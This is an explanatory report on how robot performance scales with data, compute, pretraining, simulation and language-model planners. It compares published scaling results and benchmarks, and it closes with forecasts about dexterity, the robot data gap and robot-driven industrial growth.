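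Sartor and Thompson's meta-analysis of 327 papers, cited in *Physical AI*, found that robot performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computing, and improves faster than performance on language tasks. But this is an average across very different tasks and measures. *Teach and Grow* adds that these laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, or extra computing during a single attempt. They do not describe a robot that keeps learning new skills on the job.

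*Physical AI* also identifies three assumptions people make when they use scaling laws to plan spending: every unit of data is equally informative, computing is the only cost, and a lower prediction error means a better model. All three fit robot data poorly. A thousand recordings of one arm at one table resemble each other, so they act partly like repeats of the same data. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), prediction error on new robot data followed a law in which a recording loses value each time the network trains on it again. Collecting the data also requires robots and people, which the computing budget leaves out.

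Prediction error is weakly linked to success because the average error gives every moment the same weight. A policy that is 5 cm off only while its arm crosses empty space may have a larger average error than one that is always 2 mm off, but only the second will miss a socket that has 1 mm of clearance. In the robomimic experiments, which *Physical AI* cites, the version of a policy with the lowest prediction error did significantly worse at the task than the version with the highest success rate.

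### Results from hundreds of thousands of hours

The start-up Generalist AI published a scaling law for its first model in November 2025. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, the company reports training on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces. After a fixed amount of further training on a particular task, the error in predicting the next action followed

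$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $D$ is the number of recorded movements in the original training data and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. This formula has no floor, so it predicts that the error will keep falling towards zero. Models with about a billion parameters stopped improving as training went on, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. More data therefore helped only if the company also had enough computing power for a larger model.

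Generalist also ran a smaller test of success on real robots, in which the evaluators did not know which model was running. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often after training on 5.6 hours of task data. The best models used all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data. The fitted curve predicts errors, not success rates.

Even for prediction error, a simple power law can be a poor guide to larger models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters that predict what a robot will observe next. The researchers fitted several curves to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and checked which best predicted the results for the larger ones. The best was

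$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

where $C$ is the computing used for training and the other letters are fitted constants. Unlike in an ordinary power law, the exponent changes as computing grows. The ordinary law's predictions for the larger models were two to three times further off.

The largest range of data comes from Dyna Robotics, which trains on video from cameras that people wear. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on over a million hours of such video and said performance improved without reaching a plateau. According to gmagazine, the company trained on subsets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours with the same mix of sources, and the prediction error on human video fell very slowly, as $D^{-0.018}$, where $D$ is the hours of video. Each tenfold increase in video lowers the error by about 4%, and halving the error would take about 50 million billion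 times as much video.

Success rates rose much faster than prediction error fell. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports scores of 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% on 14 tasks for the four amounts of video, after some further training on robot data, while the error fell by only about 12%. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly how a person will move next, and a small reduction in the avoidable part may be enough for a robot to complete a task. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and reached 90% at a million. If it was one of the 14 and all tasks counted equally, it produced about 6 of the 8 percentage points gained in the last step. Smooth averages can hide sudden jumps in single skills, which makes it hard to predict when a robot will be able to do a particular job.

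*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) fits a curve directly to success rates, though in a simulated benchmark called RoboTwin. With $H$ hours of video from people's point of view, the success rate followed

$$SR = a + b\log_{10} H$$

Performance rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000, or 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 90% would take nearly two million hours. But a version of the model with a different internal design and way of representing movements reached 87.9% without any of this video. On the fitted line, matching that improvement would take more than four tenfold increases in data. The researchers found that video helped more in unfamiliar conditions, so this comparison understates its benefit there.

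| Source | What increased | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, GEN-0 | Recordings of real handling, up to 270,000 hours | Prediction error | Power law |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | The same | Success on real robots | Higher with more pretraining, no fitted curve |
| *RoboJEPA* | Computing, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters | Prediction error | Power law with a changing exponent |
| gmagazine, on Dyna's model | Human video, 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours | Prediction error | Falls as $D^{-0.018}$ |
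| topicqueue, on Dyna's model | The same | Score on 14 tasks | 20% to 53% |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | Human video, 100 to 10,000 hours | Success in simulation | 71.2% to 80.0% |

*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports that success rates on 25 tasks rose as real training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. The trend was similar on three types of robot. Together with Dyna's scores, this is fair evidence that more data raises success rates as well as lowering prediction error. None of these results gives a scaling exponent that engineers could safely apply to another robot.

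### Less robot data for each new skill

Pretraining reduces the data robots need for each task, so it could speed up robotics even if robots always need further training to reach high success rates. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in blind trials, both simulated and real. According to *Physical AI*, a pretrained model needed a third to a fifth as much task data as one trained on the task alone. If recording demonstrations takes 20 of the 30 hardware days in the 100-day project, a fivefold reduction would leave 14 days of hardware work, and the project would take 21 days instead of 37.

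Generalist claims much larger effects for its second model, GEN-1, released in April 2026. The company first trained it on over half a million hours of data from devices that people wore as they worked, with no robot data. Generalist says about one hour of robot data per task was then enough to reach 99% success.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
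| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are the company's own figures for tasks it chose, and it says that other tasks did not reach 99%. The amount of data roughly doubled between the two models, but Generalist also changed its algorithms and added reinforcement learning, so the table does not isolate the effect of the extra data. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without intervention. Even if that was the only run, it would demonstrate a success rate of just 96.6% or higher, with 95% confidence.

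In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, such as opening a zip or a jar, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of data and ten small adjustments to the network, the average rose to 83%. The demonstration could also come from a simulator, although the model's pretraining included no simulated data. Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, and the skills learned from one example as more brittle than those from further training.

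If this works for longer tasks, teaching a robot would take very little hardware time. Checking that it could do the task reliably would still take hundreds of trials, so testing would become a larger share of the work.

### The cost of precision

*The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how the need for data grows with precision, using simulated demonstrations, which computers can produce without tying up robots. A simulated arm learned to put a square peg into a square hole from demonstrations generated by a program that knew the exact positions. The team varied the clearance between peg and hole from 4 to 10 mm, and also varied the number of demonstrations, mostly from a few hundred to a few thousand.

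The failure rate fell as $N^{-0.72}$ with 10 mm of clearance and as $N^{-0.19}$ with 4 mm, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations. Halving the failure rate therefore takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 mm and 38 times as many at 4 mm.

The team then fitted the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed success rate at clearance $P$:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ depend on the task and the target, and $c$ is a limit the robot cannot reach with any amount of data. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm. If the logarithms are base 2, which makes the paper's two sets of fits agree, a 90% success rate takes about 2,300 demonstrations at 10 mm, 300,000 at 5 mm and nearly 29 million at 4 mm. The last two numbers are far beyond what the team tested, and each point on its curves comes from a single training run, so only the steepness of the increase is reliable.

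The limit $c$ depended on the robot's equipment and on the program that generated its demonstrations. Adding a wrist camera or using a better program lowered it. The reality gap played no part, because the physics was identical in training and testing. The policy also had no force sensor, and earlier assembly experiments got pegs into holes by using force readings to correct the position. For precise work, buying a better sensor can therefore be cheaper than any amount of additional data.

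### How much simulated data can replace

In studies that mix simulated and real data, the benefit of simulation depends on how much real data there is. *Physical AI* describes experiments by Wei and colleagues (2025) on a robot that pushes objects, guided by camera images. Adding simulated data multiplied its success rate by two to seven when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the team also added real data. Making the simulated physics more accurate helped more than making the images more realistic. Maddukuri and colleagues (2025) found that simulated data improved real performance by 38% on average, and that the benefit remained with 400 real demonstrations.

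For tasks that depend mainly on shape and position, simulation can replace much more of the real data. The same survey reports that a model pretrained only on the 630,000 simulated movements in the InternData-A1 dataset matched π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that had learned mostly from real robots. On four tasks with closely matched simulated and real set-ups, fewer than 1,600 simulated examples were as useful as 200 real ones. Needing fewer than eight simulated examples per real one is a small drawback because they can be generated quickly. NVIDIA produced the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours for its humanoid model GR00T N1.

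Training in simulation has progressed furthest for walking. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy in simulation on about 1,000 computer-generated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. Adding new bodies improved its performance on unfamiliar robots substantially more than adding data for the same bodies. A computer can generate both the bodies and the data, so faster computing leads almost directly to a more general walking skill.

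### The 100,000-year data shortfall

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known estimate of how far robot data lag behind text and images. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset from remotely controlled robots contains about one year of data. The robots recorded that data in less than a year, so at the same rate they would need around 100,000 years to match the vision-language dataset.

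The calculation assumes that robots need as many hours as vision-language models did, that an hour of reading is worth an hour of movement, and that people will not collect data any faster. The last assumption is out of date. Generalist said in November 2025 that it was adding over 10,000 hours of data a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data (877 million hours) would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, the company would reach that total in the eleventh year.

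Most of the new data come from people, which is much cheaper than collecting data from robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* uses over 100,000 hours from hand-held grippers fitted with cameras, and Dyna's dataset contains a million hours of video. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which an hour of recording a person yielded about 1,400 demonstrations, compared with 135 from an hour of controlling a robot remotely. Adding an hour of human data also improved the policy more than adding an hour of robot data. The robot in that experiment resembled a person and used the same sensors, so other robots may gain less.

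Goldberg doubts that video can fill the gap. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software cannot recover exact finger positions from flat images, and video does not record forces. Hand-held grippers solve part of this problem because their fingers match the robot's. Most still do not measure force, and none records how the robot's arm would respond to a command. Dyna's results suggest that video helps anyway, though its robots were also trained on robot data before the test on 14 tasks.

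Simulation could easily produce enough hours of data. A thousand systems running at the speed NVIDIA reported for GR00T N1 would generate 100,000 years of demonstrations in about two months. Goldberg objects to the quality of the data. He writes that flying and walking robots learn well from simulation, but that when robots handle objects, tiny deformations and microscopic differences between surfaces change the friction, and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot drops a glass. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) repeats this argument and connects the data shortage to friction and touch.

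Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and saving their data. He would combine learned policies with conventional engineering, such as motion planning and feedback control, to make robots reliable enough to sell before they are general. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted over 100 million packages, then used it to teach robots to stack packages. A working fleet adds data without a separate collection budget, and its recordings include the failures that matter to customers. But parcel data doesn't cover tasks such as handling laundry, so the fleet has to keep taking on new kinds of work for its data to become more general. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually but gives no date.

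### Language models that control robots

General-purpose AI models offer a way to improve robots without collecting more robot data. In SO-101 Bench, Hickok's benchmark for a cheap arm and its digital twin, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol uses the camera images to write a short program for each task. The program calls software that outlines the named objects, locates them in three dimensions and calculates the joint angles for a movement. For grasping, it hands control to Galaxea 0.5, the learned policy, then checks the result and resumes control to place the object.

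This combination scored 83.2% on 916 simulated trials, while the best policies without a language model scored about 61%. Hickok compared several arrangements on 60 of the trials to find out where the advantage came from.

| Who controls the arm | Success in 60 simulated trials |
|---|---|
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, commanding each hand movement | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing programs | 67% |
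| GPT-6.1 Sol, writing programs and leaving grasps to Galaxea 0.5 | 85% |

The language model put a single object into the bin in only 1 of 12 trials when it commanded the hand directly, because it could rarely grasp anything. It did better at tasks where the object's position mattered most. Galaxea 0.5 had the opposite weakness, succeeding in 93% of the easier trials and 13% of the harder ones. Together, they succeeded in 93% of the easier trials and 77% of the harder ones.

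Four language models scored from 55% to 85% in the same setup, with the robot and grasping policy unchanged. Progress in general AI can therefore improve robots as soon as someone connects a newer model, at least for choosing objects and planning where to put them. The 60 trials with GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than $15 in total, so price was not an obstacle.

The evidence from the real arm is weaker. The combination's lead over Galaxea 0.5 alone, 64% to 53%, could easily be due to chance. The benefit was clearest in placing one object next to another, with 8 successes in 9 trials compared with 2 in 9.

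The language model also made the arm slow. Its median real trial took 197 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5, because the arm stood still while the model computed. Hickok did not count this waiting time against each trial's time limit. Faster chips will shorten the waits, but an arm that has to wait for the model cannot catch a falling cup, so quick reactions would still have to come from a policy on the robot.

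A stronger language model may be able to do more of the task itself. Hickok cites a September 2026 comparison on another benchmark, RoboDojo, in which GPT-6 Astra commanded the hand directly and ranked above all forty publicly available policies. But he also cites work on physical arms in which leading models were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish tasks in a practical number of movements. Choosing the right mug and finding a free space on the table require knowledge and planning, but holding a slippery mug depends on contact, which these models help with only indirectly.

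### Software tasks and physical tasks

METR, a research organization, measures AI progress in software work by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates this time at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates of the doubling time from other organizations are closer to four months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the newest models well.

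Robotics has no established series of this kind. The closest equivalent is an observation in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, that the most impressive robot demonstrations involve tasks that take people several minutes at most. Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate on Holson's household tasks is close to METR's 50% criterion, but the company trained its robot for hours on each task, whereas METR gives a general model a task it has not practised. GEN-1.5 is a better comparison because it succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration lasting a few seconds.

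One measurement at each standard is not enough to determine the speed of progress. The table shows how long it would take to reach eight-hour tasks from two starting points if task length grew exponentially.

| Starting length | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.8 years | 11.5 years |
| 4 minutes | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |

The results range from about two years to more than eleven, and nobody has the data to choose between them. A robot that reached eight hours would still fail half the time, and a failed physical task can break things. The robot can't undo that damage, whereas software agents can usually undo a mistake or restart from a saved copy.

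Robots' race times improved quickly, but they measure only speed at one skill. A useful yearly measure of robots' physical capability would need to repeat the same tasks in unfamiliar rooms and record how much training each robot received and how often people intervened.

### Forecasts and the constraints behind them

Forecasts of rapid growth assume that robots will build more robots. The research group Forethought argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could first raise output by directing human workers, and that factories run by robots could then expand themselves faster and faster. Because people would do the dexterous work in the first stage, robots' poor dexterity would not prevent growth from starting, but it would delay the second stage, when growth no longer depends on the number of workers.

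A simple calculation shows which physical constraints matter there. If each robot does enough work to produce $b$ new robots a year and lasts $L$ years on average, the number of robots grows at the rate

$$g = b - \frac{1}{L}$$

and doubles every $\ln 2 / g$ years. With one new robot per robot per year and a life of five years, the fleet doubles in about ten months. If robots lasted only 18 months, doubling would take about two years, and if they lasted one year, the fleet would not grow at all. Working speed matters even more in this example. Robots that lasted five years but worked at a quarter of the speed would take almost 14 years to double their number. The calculation also assumes that mines, power stations and chip factories keep up. A forecast of fast growth therefore depends on robots that are durable and quick as well as clever, and the records of robots at work provide little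 evidence on how long they last.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, expects robot hands to improve slowly. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) argues that companies are collecting the wrong data, because human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch and contact force that video does not capture. The robot hand that could hardly turn a cube without its touch sensors supports his view. The household robot that spread peanut butter using only cameras is evidence against it, and so is GEN-1, if its results are confirmed outside the company. Cheap, durable touch sensors would help overcome the obstacle he describes, while more video and faster chips would make little difference.

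Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in one respect, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot fingertip, but not ones that withstand heavy use. Making them durable requires suitable materials and long tests. Language models may quickly reduce some other obstacles on his list, such as planning a repair or knowing where a household keeps its supplies.

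Understanding AI expects that overcoming all the obstacles will take "many years — maybe even decades". It bases this forecast on a combination of constraints: objects that change shape when a robot picks them up, skills that do not carry over to new places, long tasks, breakdowns, cost and safety around people. The newsletter's argument about generalization is partly economic. Companies can already train a robot for one task with great effort, but conventional machines do most of the jobs that would justify that effort. If GEN-1.5's ability to learn from one example extended to longer tasks, this argument would be much weaker, though the points about breakdowns and safety would still apply.

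Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told the newsletter Understanding AI that long tasks do not worry him. He thinks that robot companies should build skills lasting five to ten minutes and that general-purpose AI companies will solve the planning. Hickok's combination of a language model and a grasping policy works roughly this way, but over much shorter periods. Understanding AI doubts that planning and doing can be kept so separate, because people often learn something during a task that changes the plan. For example, a person assembling a cabinet might feel a screw begin to strip, then stop and fetch a different one. A planner that receives only a report of success or failure from the hand would receive that information too late.
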